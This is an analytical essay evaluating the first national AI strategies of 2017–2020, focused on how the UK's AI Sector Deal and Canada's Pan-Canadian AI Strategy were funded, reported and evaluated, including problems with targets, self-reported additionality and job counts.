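# Evaluating the Outcomes of the First National AI Strategies, 2017–2020

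## The first national AI strategies and what they promised

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for developing artificial intelligence in its country and steering the effects. Stanford HAI's annual AI statistics report, the *2021 AI Index Report*, defines the term as any policy document that aims to support AI development while maximizing its benefits for society, excluding general innovation or digital plans in which AI is one item among many. Canada published the first strategy in 2017, and more than 30 other countries and regions had followed by December 2020. The first-wave strategies are the national and EU-wide plans from 2017 to 2020 and the programs governments funded under them.

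A count of strategies shows only that governments wrote them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the same warning about its newer count, which it treats as a record of policy intent rather than progress.

The first national AI strategies contain similar measures but differ in emphasis. The OECD's *Review of national policy initiatives in support of digital and AI‑driven innovation* examines four of them and finds measures to strengthen research, help businesses adopt AI and develop standards for its ethical use. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues, 2025) describes Canada as pursuing academic excellence, South Korea skills, Germany technological sovereignty, and Finland education and AI services for public administration. Judging every strategy by the same measure will therefore favour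 some countries over others.

### Why so many governments acted at once

According to The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy*, American firms were hiring away Canadian students and professors, and university administrators and company executives lobbied the federal government for money to stop it. In response, the March 2017 budget committed CAD 125 million to a strategy that CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, would run, according to the finance ministry announcement *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2017).

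China's State Council followed in July 2017 with a plan that reflected different concerns. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition, which other developed countries were already treating as a matter of competitiveness and national security. It also describes AI as a new engine for a maturing economy and a help with an aging population.

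The European governments made similar arguments. In the foreword to the UK government's 2018 *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal*, an agreement with industry and universities, ministers warned that other countries would take the opportunity if Britain chose to "wait and see". President Emmanuel Macron wanted to make France a major player in AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from Campus France, the agency that promotes French universities abroad. The first objective in the German federal government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* was to make Germany and Europe global leaders in developing and using AI.

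Countries adopted AI strategies partly because other countries were adopting them. This makes it harder to evaluate what the strategies achieved, because the obvious comparison is with similar countries that had no strategy, and by 2020 few of those remained.

### What each government put on paper

| Adopter and date | Money promised | Main instruments | Numerical target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
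| Canada, March 2017 | CAD 125 million, 2017–2022 | Research chairs; three AI institutes | None: "increase the number" of researchers and graduates | CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*; Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* |
| China, July 2017 | None stated | Research programs; support for leading companies; training | Core AI industry above RMB 150 billion by 2020, 400 billion by 2025, 1 trillion by 2030 | DigiChina |
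| France, March 2018 | €1.5 billion public, plus €500 million private | Research institutes and chairs; computing; health data; defense | Sources conflict (see below) | Campus France |
| United Kingdom, 2018 | Up to £950 million | Research grants; doctoral centers; new advisory and delivery bodies | Research spending across the whole economy at 2.4% of GDP by 2027 | UK government |
| Germany, November 2018 | About €3 billion to 2025 | Professorships; research centers and application hubs | At least 100 additional professorships; at least 12 centers and hubs | German federal government |
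| European Union, 2018 | At least €1 billion a year for research, at least €4.9 billion for the rest | Coordination of member states; shared data; ethics guidelines | Investment levels | Stanford HAI |
| United States, 2019 | None stated | Priority for AI in federal research; technical standards; training | None | Stanford HAI |
| Singapore, 2019 | None in the strategy; SGD 150 million over five years for a 2017 program | Five national projects, from transport to safety | None beyond the five projects | Stanford HAI |

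The money column is a poor guide to how much a country spent on AI, because a government with large existing programs could publish a strategy without a budget. The American document contained no budget, yet US civilian agencies budgeted $1.5 billion for AI research for fiscal year 2021 alone, and the defense department had asked for about $5 billion more.

Most of the numerical promises concern money or posts. Germany's are typical and were easy to check. *KI in Schulen*, published by Regensburger Nachrichten, summarized a government answer to parliament reporting 150 additional AI professorships, 50% above the target. Britain's 2.4% goal covers research in all fields, so AI policy could succeed or fail without changing the figure much. China is the major exception, because it set a target for the size of an industry. Saudi Arabia, a latecomer in 2020, also set economic targets for 2030: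 20,000 trained specialists, $20 billion in investment and at least 300 startups.

Even China's plan, which set revenue targets for its AI industry, lacks an official baseline. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) pointed out that the plan gives no revenue figure for 2017, and used an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan from the research firm iiMedia instead. From that starting point, the industry would have had to more than double every year to reach the 2020 target of 150 billion, but would then need to grow only about 20% a year to reach the 2030 target. Without an official baseline, nobody can tell whether the planners expected growth to slow this sharply or whether iiMedia and the State Council were measuring different industries. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and it would mean that a tenfold rise could come largely from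 defining "core AI" more broadly.

Pelissari and colleagues searched the strategies or equivalent documents of twelve countries for indicators that a government could use to track its progress. Five countries used indicators systematically (Germany, Argentina, Canada, South Korea and Mexico). France, India and the United Kingdom did not but planned to, though the British document in the sample is later than the Sector Deal. Australia, Chile, China and the United States neither used them systematically nor planned to. This classification is rough. China set numerical revenue targets, so it belongs in the last group only if an indicator must be something that officials undertake to track. France is classed as lacking indicators, but elsewhere the paper lists it as one of only three EU members, with Finland and Hungary, to have outlined them; the two statements may rest on different French documents.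 Having indicators also does not guarantee that a government can use them. Argentina's plan, for example, defines more than 70 but names no data source for any of them.

### Announced, new and spent

The headline sums in the table are the amounts announced. Several other figures come between an announcement and the final payment, and officials, journalists and critics tend to use them all interchangeably.

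Britain's £950 million package is the easiest to break down because the government published the split. Up to £603 million was newly allocated, and up to £342 million, more than a third of the package, came from existing budgets. The total also includes contributions from industry and universities.

The best source for France is the national audit court's report, *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (Cour des comptes, 2025). The state initially planned €1,527 million for the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, and committed about €1,272 million, most of it redeployed from existing funds. A commitment is a legal undertaking to pay, and some payments continued until 2025. Research got more than planned, while higher education below doctoral level received none of its planned €128 million. The court presents these figures as approximate because the ministries had great difficulty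 reconstructing them.

Germany shows the widest gap between promised and delivered funding. In 2020 the government raised its commitment from €3 billion to €5 billion. By May 2023 only €1.28 billion, about a quarter, had been spent, according to the German AI industry's association, the KI Bundesverband (2023). The association wanted faster spending, so it had an incentive to choose a low figure, and the program still had more than two years to run. But the government's own figure was also below €5 billion. Answering a question in the Bundestag after November 2023, it put the additional funds made available so far for 2018 to 2025 at €3.5 billion. Both figures can be right, since the government counted money budgeted and the association counted money spent.

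The order of countries can reverse depending on whether we compare announced budgets or public contracts. Germany promised roughly three times as much as Britain, but in the public contracts that Stanford HAI collected for 2013 to 2024, Britain has $1.6 billion of AI work and Germany $505 million. Contract records normally leave out grants to universities, where a good deal of German strategy money went, so this does not prove that Britain did more. But we also cannot tell which government made the larger effort from announced budgets alone, including those in the table above.

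### One research chair, step by step

Even perfect spending data would show only what a government put in. Evaluators use a small set of terms to describe what came of the spending, and the funded research chairs at the center of Canada's strategy are a useful example. A chair is a university post for an established researcher, with money for a laboratory and students.

Suppose a government pays CAD 1 million for one chair over five years. That sum is the **input**. The **output** is what the money directly delivers, such as a professor in the post, a working laboratory and a few doctoral students. Germany's 150 professorships are also outputs. The **outcome** is what changes as a result. For example, a researcher who would have left for California might stay, as might some of the students.

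A **logic model** is a chart evaluators use to show how a program's activities are meant to lead to its outcomes. For a research chair, the chart might begin with the government funding a competition and a university appointing the winner, who stays in the country and recruits students (immediate outcome). The students then graduate and take jobs nearby (intermediate outcome), and the country's AI sector becomes stronger (final outcome). Each step is an assumption that could prove wrong. For example, the students may be excellent but all move abroad, and the program will still report that every chair is filled.

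Nobody can observe the **counterfactual**, which is what would have happened without the chair. In a hypothetical program, the government spends CAD 100 million on 100 chairs, and after five years 80 of the holders still work in the country. If 65 of them would have stayed anyway, the program's **additionality**, the part of the result that would not have occurred without the public money, is 15 researchers. The program therefore cost CAD 1.25 million for each researcher who stayed, but about CAD 6.7 million for each one who stayed because of it. Both figures are correct, and a ministry will naturally report the lower one.

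The 65 would usually come from a comparison group, such as the runners-up in the same competition or similar professors in a country without chairs. Neither is ideal. Selection committees pick the strongest candidates, who also have the best offers from abroad, and people who apply for a Canadian chair are often already inclined to live in Canada. **Attribution** means showing that the chair made the difference. If an American company opened a laboratory in Montreal the same year, a professor may have stayed for the consulting income. A chair that draws a professor from Toronto to Edmonton helps Edmonton but doesn't add to Canada's total.

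### Four outcomes and how to measure them

Four kinds of outcome matter most for the first wave: talent, firms, research and safety capacity.

The natural measure for talent is a retention rate, the share of a defined group of researchers who still work in the country after a set time. The group has to be fixed in advance. Counting only people who accepted a chair would leave out everyone who turned one down and left. The United States, Canada's rival, set a high standard for comparison. Among foreign students who finished AI doctorates in North America in 2019, 81.8% stayed in the United States. That figure covers only their first jobs, and a good measure would also count who remained after five years.

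In 2020, private investment in AI rose 9.3% worldwide while the number of newly funded companies fell for the third year running, so an evaluator could have called the year a boom or a slump, depending on the measure. It would be better to track companies that got public support alongside similar ones that did not, and compare how many survive and how many people they employ.

AI journal publications grew 34.5% between 2019 and 2020 alone, so almost any country's count rose whether or not it had a strategy. A country's share of the world total is a more informative measure of research, and its share of the most cited work is better still, though the result depends on whether one counts journal or conference papers. In 2020 China passed the United States in AI journal citations, but the United States kept its lead in cited conference papers, the main outlet for much of the field.

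Safety capacity means the people, institutions, budgets and tools a country has for finding and reducing dangers from AI systems. The first-wave documents address it in different ways. Britain set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the EU drew up ethics guidelines, the United States stressed technical standards for safe systems, and China committed to having "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025. None of these commitments was quantified. Published principles are outputs that take little effort to produce, so a good measure would compare staff, budgets and access to the most advanced systems before and after each strategy, then track how many systems the staff tested, what faults they found, and whether the developers fixed them.

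### What changed after 2022

Large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce code, became a mass product when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most first-wave plans were then midway through or just ending. France had not anticipated this kind of AI when it announced the second phase of its strategy a year earlier, and had to move money to it. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* records new French measures and a special commission in 2023. Canada, whose 2017 plan was about professors and students, now has a strategy for "sovereign" computing and an AI safety institute. Around 2018 people asked governments whether their countries were keeping researchers and starting companies, but five years later they asked whether their countries had their own large models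 and the specialized computing power to train and run them. The number of state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025.

The French auditors rightly note that AI is no longer the same kind of issue as in 2018. An evaluator therefore has to ask both whether a government did what it set out to do and whether that turned out to be useful. A government could, for example, create the hundred professorships it planned and find that they did little good. The AI boom also makes simple before-and-after comparisons unreliable. France has more than 1,000 AI startups, twice as many as in 2021, but ChatGPT arrived during that period, so the doubling alone doesn't show how much of the growth was due to the French state and how much to OpenAI.

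## Governments' own progress reports: the United Kingdom

The first evidence on a strategy usually comes from the government that wrote it. The UK government reported on its AI Sector Deal, a package of up to £950 million from April 2018, in *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019) and *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (May 2021). Both are mostly lists of what the government had funded, founded or announced, under headings such as "People" and "Infrastructure".

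### Sorting the claims

The 2019 list has 15 entries and the 2021 list has 24. If an entry that only announces a program counts as an input, and an output has to exist already (a committee, a guide, a finished pilot), the lists divide like this:

| Type of claim | 2019 | 2021 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 12 | 11 | £30 million for the Bayes Centre, a data science center in Edinburgh |
| Output | 3 | 13 | Three pilots of "data trusts", legal structures for sharing data |
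| Outcome | 0 | 0 | None |

Some of these classifications are arbitrary. The £13 million for 40 AI and data projects is an input under this rule, but the 40 projects could equally be counted as outputs. No reclassification would put anything in the bottom row. The closest candidate is 60 scientific jobs at a new computing center in north-west England, but the money pays for those jobs.

The rise from 3 outputs to 13 is progress, since the 2019 list consisted largely of announcements. But five of the 13 are publications, such as guidelines on buying AI for the public sector, and their release does not show that any hospital or council changed how it buys. No entry in either list has a baseline or a comparison group. For example, the government set up the £46 million Turing AI Fellowships to attract and retain leading researchers, but neither list gives the number who came or stayed.

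Some figures in the 2019 report look like outcomes, but they describe the whole sector or predate the Deal. The report cites outside estimates by Tech Nation and MMC Ventures that venture capital for British AI companies had risen almost sixfold in five years, at least four of them before the Deal, and that Britain had a third of Europe's AI companies. Britain's joint first place in a ranking of open government data is for 2017, the year before the Deal.

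The money is also hard to follow. The sums in the 2021 list add up to about £630 million, while the headline figure in the same document is "near £1 billion". The £630 million includes a contribution from IBM, several amounts given only as "up to", and the whole £50 million of a Northern Irish city deal that is only partly about AI. Some entries give no amount, so the missing third may well have been spent, but a reader can't tell.

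For the industry-funded master's degrees in AI, the 2021 list includes 18 sponsoring companies but not the number of students. The government had promised to support up to 200 places starting in September 2019. An evaluation by the consultancy Ecorys later gave the number of places filled.

### The industry-funded master's degrees

A 2017 government-commissioned review of the AI industry recommended creating more master's places and having companies pay for them. The government chose the Institute of Coding, which had contacts at universities and employers across the country, as the broker. The institute found companies willing to sponsor students and introduced those companies to universities. Each company paid for a scholarship, a work placement or both, and the universities ran the courses. Public money covered only the broker, at £394,000 over three academic years. The business case projected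 200 extra places in the first year and about £5 million from industry.

The Ecorys team (Campbell-Jack, Lillis and colleagues, 2022) found that companies had supported 55 scholarships and placements in the first year, 52 in the second and at least 17 in the third, for a total of 125. The Institute estimated that companies had spent about £1.3 million, or roughly £10,400 for each scholarship or placement, compared with the £25,000 that the business case implied. Institute staff blamed COVID-19, and one recalled that about half of placements nationally were cancelled. The pandemic hurt the later years, but it can't explain the first year's shortfall, because the 200 students were due to start in September 2019, more than four months before the virus reached Britain.

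Even the figure of 125 overstates the number of master's places. In the first two years, 61 of the 107 offers were work placements with no scholarship, which may help a student but don't create a place on a course. The other 46 included a scholarship.

Not all of the offers can be attributed to the program. One company provided 20 of the first year's 55 offers by continuing an existing arrangement with the university under the program's name, for its own employees only. Without those 20, the program added at most 105 offers. The evaluators also couldn't tell whether another company's 13 scholarships in the second year would have happened anyway, and excluding those as well lowers the figure to 92. Excluding both groups raises the public cost per offer from about £3,150 to £4,300.

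The UK government's *IMAI Evaluation Cover Letter*, published with the evaluation in December 2022, presented the same program as a success that had drawn in £3.3 of industry money for every £1 of public money. The ratio is £1.3 million divided by £394,000. The evaluators could not verify the industry figure because the money went directly from companies to students. They used the ratio as a simplified benefit-cost ratio and called it indicative, but even that overstates its value, because a company's spending on scholarships is a cost to the company. The benefit would be what the graduates went on to do, which nobody measured.

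No graduate took part in the evaluation. The government had not required the Institute to collect data on students and had left student outcomes out of the evaluators' remit. As a result, nobody knows how many students passed, took AI jobs or stayed in the country, even though the program existed to close a skills gap. The closest thing to evidence is a second-hand report from one university that the funding had helped several women go on to doctorates.

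The evaluators interviewed 23 people, ten of them from companies, and surveyed the 442 companies on the Institute's mailing list, of which 12 replied. Half of those 12 had never heard of the program. Sponsors mostly joined to find new staff, and they valued the contacts with universities. All three current sponsors who answered the question said they were likely to take part again. The main objection was that a company could pay for a student who then went to work for somebody else, much as the government could fund students who then left the country. Several companies preferred apprenticeships, since they already pay a compulsory levy to fund them and apprentices tend to stay.

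The evaluation also shows that two accurate descriptions of the same program can give very different impressions. Officials stressed that 12 of the 17 participating universities were outside London and the South East. The evaluators found that none of the 17 were in the North East, the North West, Yorkshire or the East Midlands, which together have a third of England's population. (The Institute of Coding's *Responding to the AI skills gap through the Industrial Masters for AI* (2022) gives 120 universities, which may be a count of those offering suitable courses.) Likewise, Institute staff could say that they had met every annual target the Office for AI set them, because the 200 places were in the business case but never in the grant agreement, and a progress report based on the agreement would have shown the program fully on track.

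Campbell-Jack and colleagues offered the government three options: end the program, keep it as it was, or keep it with changes. If the government chose changes, they advised writing the program's real aims into the delivery partner's targets and making the partner record who the students were and what became of them. In their letter, officials conceded the failings in data, targets and publicity, and pointed to improvements in another part of the Deal, the conversion courses that teach AI to graduates of other subjects. Those courses did far better on numbers. An evaluation for the Office for Students, England's university regulator, expected at least 6,000 graduates against a target of 2,500. A follow-on study, the Office for Students' *AI and data science postgraduate conversion course scholarship programme*, uses student records and surveys of graduates, which the master's program lacked.

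### The Deal as a whole

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the AI Sector Deal as a whole. Evaluations exist only for components such as these two.

The government set up the Industrial Strategy Council in 2018 to monitor the wider industrial strategy, which included the AI Sector Deal. The Council's *Sector Deals* page lists economic indicators for each sector as its measures for such agreements. These would have shown how British AI was doing but could not have isolated the Deal's contribution. The government dropped the strategy in 2021, and a minister told the House of Lords that April that the Council would no longer be needed to monitor and evaluate it (Parallel Parliament, 2021). The Council disbanded. Officials nonetheless referred to "the success of the AI Sector Deal" in their letter of December 2022.

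The same was true beyond AI. The National Audit Office's *Supporting the UK's priority industry sectors* (2025) counted five industrial strategies and growth plans in ten years. It also found that the business department's main industry group had monitoring and evaluation evidence for only 11 of its 32 support initiatives. The Productivity Institute paper *UK's Industrial Policy* (2021) blames inconsistent policy for the failure to use results in later decisions. That seems right for the Deal. Doctoral students who started in 2019 would have finished around 2023, two years after the strategy that funded them had ended, when ministers had little reason to ask about their outcomes.

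### The case for progress reports

Progress reports are quick and cheap to produce. The first one on the Deal took about a year, while the master's evaluation came out almost four years after the government announced the program, too late to change any of its three intakes. Progress reports also put promises on record. In the 2019 report, the government committed to holding the AI Council's first meeting by that summer, which anyone could check. It also announced 2,500 places on conversion courses, which gave later evaluators a figure to test. A department that has to publish such commitments each year will find it harder to end a program without public notice.

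The list's weakness is that the department chooses what goes on it. The 2021 achievements left out the 200 master's places when the Institute had recorded only 107 offers. Such a list is good evidence that a center opened or a guide came out, but weaker evidence on quantities, because the department can replace a disappointing number with the names of sponsors. It offers almost no evidence of effects. Even honest and more frequent reporting would not fix that, because the department would also need to know what similar students, firms or researchers did without the money.

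### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

When the British government launched a new Industrial Strategy in June 2025, it promised that an independent council would evaluate progress and impact and report every year. In December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall (2025), wrote to the House of Commons committee that oversees her department, promising that each action in the plans for digital technology and life sciences would have a single accountable owner "bound by metrics and headline targets".

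The letter reports one real outcome. In the six years after their first research grant, businesses increased employment by 21% and turnover by 23% relative to similar firms without support. These figures cover research grants in general, not just those for AI, and firms that win grants may be better run than those that don't. Still, the estimate uses a comparison group, which the Sector Deal reports lacked. The committee had asked how to measure Britain's sovereign AI capability, meaning its ability to build and run AI at home. Kendall's reply listed spending of up to £500 million for a new unit, £250 million for computing and £137 million for AI in science, but gave no way to tell whether the capability had grown.

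Later reports are mixed. In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* update that it had met its commitments on 38 of 50 actions, a measure of delivery. The accompanying infographic, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), gives a baseline and a target for computing capacity. It also lists £68 billion of pledged investment, but does not estimate how much would have come anyway.

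The government's fullest progress report is the June 2026 update to its *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*, which has a chapter of metrics under five goals for 2035. Officials explain their methods more openly than they did in 2019. For instance, they say that the figure of 100,000 young people reached by a skills program is the sum of event attendances, competition entries and website registrations, and may count some people more than once. But the metrics describe the entire sector, including companies, wages, patents and university spinouts, and many date from 2024, before the plan began. They could serve as a baseline in later years, but for now they play much the same role as the venture capital figures did in 2019.

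techUK, the industry's trade association, reached a similar verdict. In techUK's *The Industrial Strategy* (2026) it judged that the government had carried out 60% of the plan's commitments, but that only two of the plan's 13 areas were already having a significant positive impact on its members. It described the achievements so far as inputs rather than outcomes, and wasn't alarmed, because many of the measures need years. The association wants the plan to survive a change of prime minister, so it had a motive to be patient, though after one year patience is also reasonable.

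Evaluation has improved more for individual programs than for the strategies they belong to. DSIT hired Ipsos to take baseline measurements for the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund, which shares the cost of AI training with small firms, and to assess its impact later, according to DSIT's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026). The Office for AI did not do this in 2019, so it did not learn what became of its master's students.

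In March 2026 the Commons committee found "major shortfalls" in how the government tracked its regional innovation policies, which made it impossible to evaluate them. The government's reply, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Flying Blind* (2026), promised yearly data on priority clusters of innovative firms and evaluations of a new £500 million regional fund. It rejected a separate national framework and warned that collecting more data costs money and burdens researchers and businesses. That concern is fair for a small grant but less so for a record £86 billion research budget. The reply also sets a target for UKRI, the main public research funder, of at least £3 of private investment for every £1 of public money. By that measure the industry-funded master's program succeeded, partly because its figures included 20 offers that one company was already making.

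## Program evaluations based on surveys: Canada

Canada's Financial Administration Act requires departments to evaluate, at least once every five years, any continuing grant program that spends CAD 5 million or more a year. This makes evaluation harder to drop than in Britain, where the government closed the council that was supposed to evaluate its industrial strategy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department in charge of the AI strategy, has its own branch carry out the evaluations, and the department's top official approves the results, according to its evaluation plan (ISED, 2025).

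The branch has now evaluated both phases of the strategy, mainly by asking the people who received or distributed the funding what effects it had.

### The first phase, inside an evaluation of CIFAR

CIFAR runs the first phase of the AI strategy and general research programs on subjects from genetics to quantum materials. ISED (2022) evaluated all federal funding for CIFAR together, covering April 2016 to March 2021. By March 2021, the department had paid CIFAR CAD 66.1 million for AI, about half of the CAD 125 million promised for 2017–2022.

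The report came out in May 2022. The government had already announced the second phase in its April 2021 budget, with more than three times the first phase's funding, spread over ten years, so the published findings came too late to inform the decision to renew.

The evaluators read documents, reviewed the performance data that CIFAR collects, held 31 interviews and wrote five case studies. They also surveyed researchers and received 219 replies, a response rate of 30%. Only 52 of the respondents held AI chairs.

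Their findings on AI were favorable throughout. Of the 52 chairs, 39 agreed that the strategy helped attract people skilled in AI to Canada, and 38 agreed that it helped keep them there. The three national institutes it funds (Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto) supervised 1,431 students and postdoctoral researchers in 2020–21, up from 504 three years earlier. Fifteen of the chairs had applied for a patent or other intellectual property. Interviewees found the program efficient, and none suggested another way of delivering it.

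The evaluators planned to survey students but did not, because CIFAR had contact details only for the early-career fellows in its general programs. The evaluation of Britain's industry-funded master's degrees has the same gap. It is a serious one, because training students was much of the program's purpose. The evaluators examined chair spending at only one institute, where 42% of the money went to graduate students' pay and training.

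The evaluators also warned that many interviewees either delivered the program or benefited from it, and so might be too positive. To reduce this bias, they promised confidentiality and compared answers across groups and with other sources. The comparisons were of limited help because most of the other groups, and at least one of the other sources, also had a stake in the program. As evidence that Canada was gaining talent, the evaluators cited the *Pan Canadian AI Strategy Impact Assessment Report* (2020) and credited it to Accenture alone, but CIFAR, the organization under evaluation, helped write it.

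CIFAR's performance data also had faults, including implausibly high values and double-counted papers. One of the two recommendations was to fix the publication data, and the other concerned equity and diversity. ISED's *Management Response and Action Plan* accepted both and promised new indicators, targets and data checks by the end of 2022. Neither recommendation called for an estimate of what would have happened without the funding.

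### Targets that were hard to miss

Both evaluations compare results with targets, and in most cases the results are far ahead:

| Phase | What officials counted | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Partnerships | 46 by March 2020 | 52 in 2017–18; 202 in 2020–21 |
| First | International policy consultations by chairs | 5 by March 2023 | 118 by March 2021 |
| First | Media interviews by chairs | 50 by March 2021 | 465 |
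| Second | Active partnerships | 250 by March 2026 | 314 in 2021–22 |
| Second | Projects on AI's effects on society | 2 a year | 14 to 25 a year |
| Second | Institutes' engagements with outside organizations | 450 by 2026 | 907 in 2024–25 |
| Second | Organizations working with the institutes | 800 by 2026 | 713 |

The first-phase target for partnerships was lower than the number that already existed in the strategy's first year. Planners in 2017 may have had little data on which to base targets, but by the second phase they had earlier results. Even so, the institutes beat the 2026 partnership target in the second phase's first year, and the target of 550 papers was well below the 880 they had reported for 2020–21.

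Results can be good even when targets are low, and going from 52 partnerships to 202 in three years is real growth. But a target that a program exceeds twentyfold doesn't help anyone judge how well it did, and a reader who sees a long row of "exceeded" will probably conclude more than the numbers support. Results close to their targets are more informative. Examples are the 713 organizations and the 47% of revenue that Amii raised outside the federal government, just short of the institutes' goal of half.

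### How the second evaluation worked

The second phase is worth CAD 443.8 million from 2021 to 2031, although CAD 48 million of that goes to CIFAR's general programs. It continued the research chairs and added money for business. The institutes got CAD 60 million to help companies use AI. Another CAD 125 million went to the five Global Innovation Clusters, industry networks that share the cost of projects with companies.

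ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) covers all of the strategy except the standards program. Its January 2025 publication date is probably a mistake, since the evaluation period runs to March 31, 2025, and the department's June 2025 plan still listed the evaluation as unfinished.

The evaluators began from a logic model with nine outcomes in three layers:

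- **Immediate:** more joint projects and training with companies, more investment in commercial AI projects, more support for research and training, and more collaboration between researchers and other organizations.
- **Intermediate:** companies become better able to develop, adopt or sell AI, knowledge spreads, and Canada produces more highly qualified people.
- **Ultimate:** the AI sector brings economic and social benefits, and Canada keeps its international standing in AI research.

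In one case study, a company used cluster money to develop a drilling device that corrects its own course during mineral extraction. The investment is an immediate outcome, which an evaluator can confirm from the contract. The company's new ability to write the algorithms is an intermediate outcome. The evidence for it is the company's own statement that the technology would otherwise be less advanced. Any benefit to the Canadian economy would come later, if mines buy the device.

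The evidence gets thinner towards the top of the model, where the evaluators relied largely on international rankings, interviewees' opinions and respondents' estimates.

The evaluators had five kinds of evidence: documents and literature, performance and financial data from the funded organizations, four case studies, five surveys and 38 interviews. They interviewed six of the department's managers, 14 executives and board members of the funded organizations, three members of a CIFAR program committee, and 15 people who held AI chairs or sat on a scientific advisory committee. All 38 had a part in running the strategy, advising on it or receiving its money. Companies contributed evidence only through the surveys and case studies, and the evaluators chose the case studies in consultation with the strategy's stakeholders.

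| Survey group | Contacted | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chairs | 120 | 72 | 60% |
| Leaders of cluster projects | 61 | 34 | 56% |
| Mila's industry partners | 228 | 68 | 30% |
| Vector's industry partners | 112 | 34 | 30% |
| Amii's industry partners | 334 | 67 | 20% |

These response rates are respectable for surveys of busy people, and much higher than in the British master's evaluation, where 12 of 442 companies replied. The first two groups sent enough replies to describe what most chairs and project leaders think. The institutes' partners did not, because only 169 of 674 replied.

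Vector surveyed its own partners, while the department surveyed the partners of Amii and Mila. None of the five surveys went to students, to companies that had applied and been turned down, or to researchers who had refused a chair and left.

### One hundred percent or 65 percent

Amii reported that in 2024–25 all of its industry partners were better equipped to develop, adopt, use or sell AI. Mila reported 76% and Vector 79%. The target was 50 to 70%. In the surveys, 65% of partners across the three institutes said that their institute had made a significant difference to developing or improving their AI solutions.

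Some of this gap comes from differences in the questions. A company can be "better equipped" after a single good workshop, but a significant effect on a product is much harder to achieve. Amii's figure may be roughly right for its question, because none of its partners in the department's survey reported "no noticeable impact" on their AI knowledge and skills, while ten of Mila's did.

Amii also reported that 100% of its partners had new or improved products, services or processes, a higher share than the department's survey found on nearly the same question. In that survey, 44 of Amii's 67 respondents (66%) reported a new or improved AI solution, assuming each ticked only one answer. Around 19 companies across the three institutes skipped the question, but even if all of them were Amii's, the share would rise only to a little over 90%.

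The share of partners reporting a benefit also falls as the questions get closer to a company's financial results. Of the institutes' partners, 86% thought the engagement had helped their growth and competitiveness, and 58% reported a moderate or significant gain in productivity. But 14% reported lower costs, 12% higher revenue and 4%, or six companies, higher profit. Much of the institutes' work is with early-stage products, so it is too early to expect large profits, but the partners' belief that they had become more competitive is not evidence that their profits rose.

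There is also outside evidence against the survey answers about productivity. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, reports in its *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy* that its earlier research found no short-term productivity gains among businesses that adopted AI between 2020 and 2022. Those businesses were not the institutes' partners, and the period largely predates generative AI, so both results could be true. Managers who have just spent months on an AI project may also overestimate its effect.

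If 65% of the respondents, about 110 companies, saw a significant effect, the share among all partners could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the 505 partners who didn't reply saw one, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely. Companies with a good experience probably replied more often, which would put the true share somewhat below 65%, though the survey can't show how far below.

### How many jobs

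The job figures are self-reported. Companies in cluster projects forecast that they would create 562 jobs by 2025–26 and maintain another 1,006. In the evaluation, project leaders reported an average of 3.6 additional full-time jobs per project so far. Over 45 projects, that is 162 jobs, less than a third of the 562 forecast.

The evaluators attribute the shortfall to delays, which is plausible because the clusters had received CAD 21.2 million by March 2024, against CAD 48 million planned by then and CAD 125 million in total. The forecast of 562 may still prove correct, but quoting it as an achieved result would be misleading.

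Some of the 162 jobs would have existed without the program. To estimate how many, the evaluators asked recipients what they would have done without the money, a method called **self-reported additionality**. Thirty-eight percent of project leaders said they would not have gone ahead. The others said they would have gone ahead on a smaller scale, later (by 1.7 years on average) or with fewer staff.

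If the jobs are spread evenly across projects, about 62 of the 162 (38%) exist only because of the program. The other 100 belong to projects that would have happened in some form without it. The program added one job if a project would otherwise have hired three people instead of four, and if a project would only have started later, the program added its jobs just for the length of the delay. Based on these answers, the program added between 62 and 162 jobs.

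This range is the most useful estimate the job data allow, but it depends on several assumptions. The percentages match 12 of about 32 companies, so the lower figure would have moved by 10 to 15 jobs if two or three companies had answered differently. The projects that would not have gone ahead may be larger or smaller than the rest. The calculation also ignores where the new employees came from. Since 37% of project leaders named attracting and keeping AI experts as a major barrier, some of the hires probably left other Canadian employers, so the national gain could be below 62 jobs.

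The cost per job depends just as much on which job count is used. The CAD 21.2 million works out to about CAD 131,000 per job for 162 jobs and about CAD 341,000 for 62. Both are too low, because the evaluators started work after March 2024 and the clusters kept receiving money.

### Can recipients judge their own counterfactual?

Economists have long criticized this method. Overman (2012), in *Evaluation and self-report additionality*, criticized British government evaluations for relying too readily on recipients' "guesstimates" of what would not have happened without the program.

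Recipients have an incentive to say the money was essential, because they may want more of it. Even honest managers have to guess what would have happened without it. The Canadian answers show signs of both problems. Among cluster project leaders, 88% said the program gave them funding that was not available from other sources, but 22% said that without it they would have used their own funds. At least three companies must have given both answers. The published list of answers also has no entry for projects that would have gone ahead unchanged, so any companies in that position don't appear.

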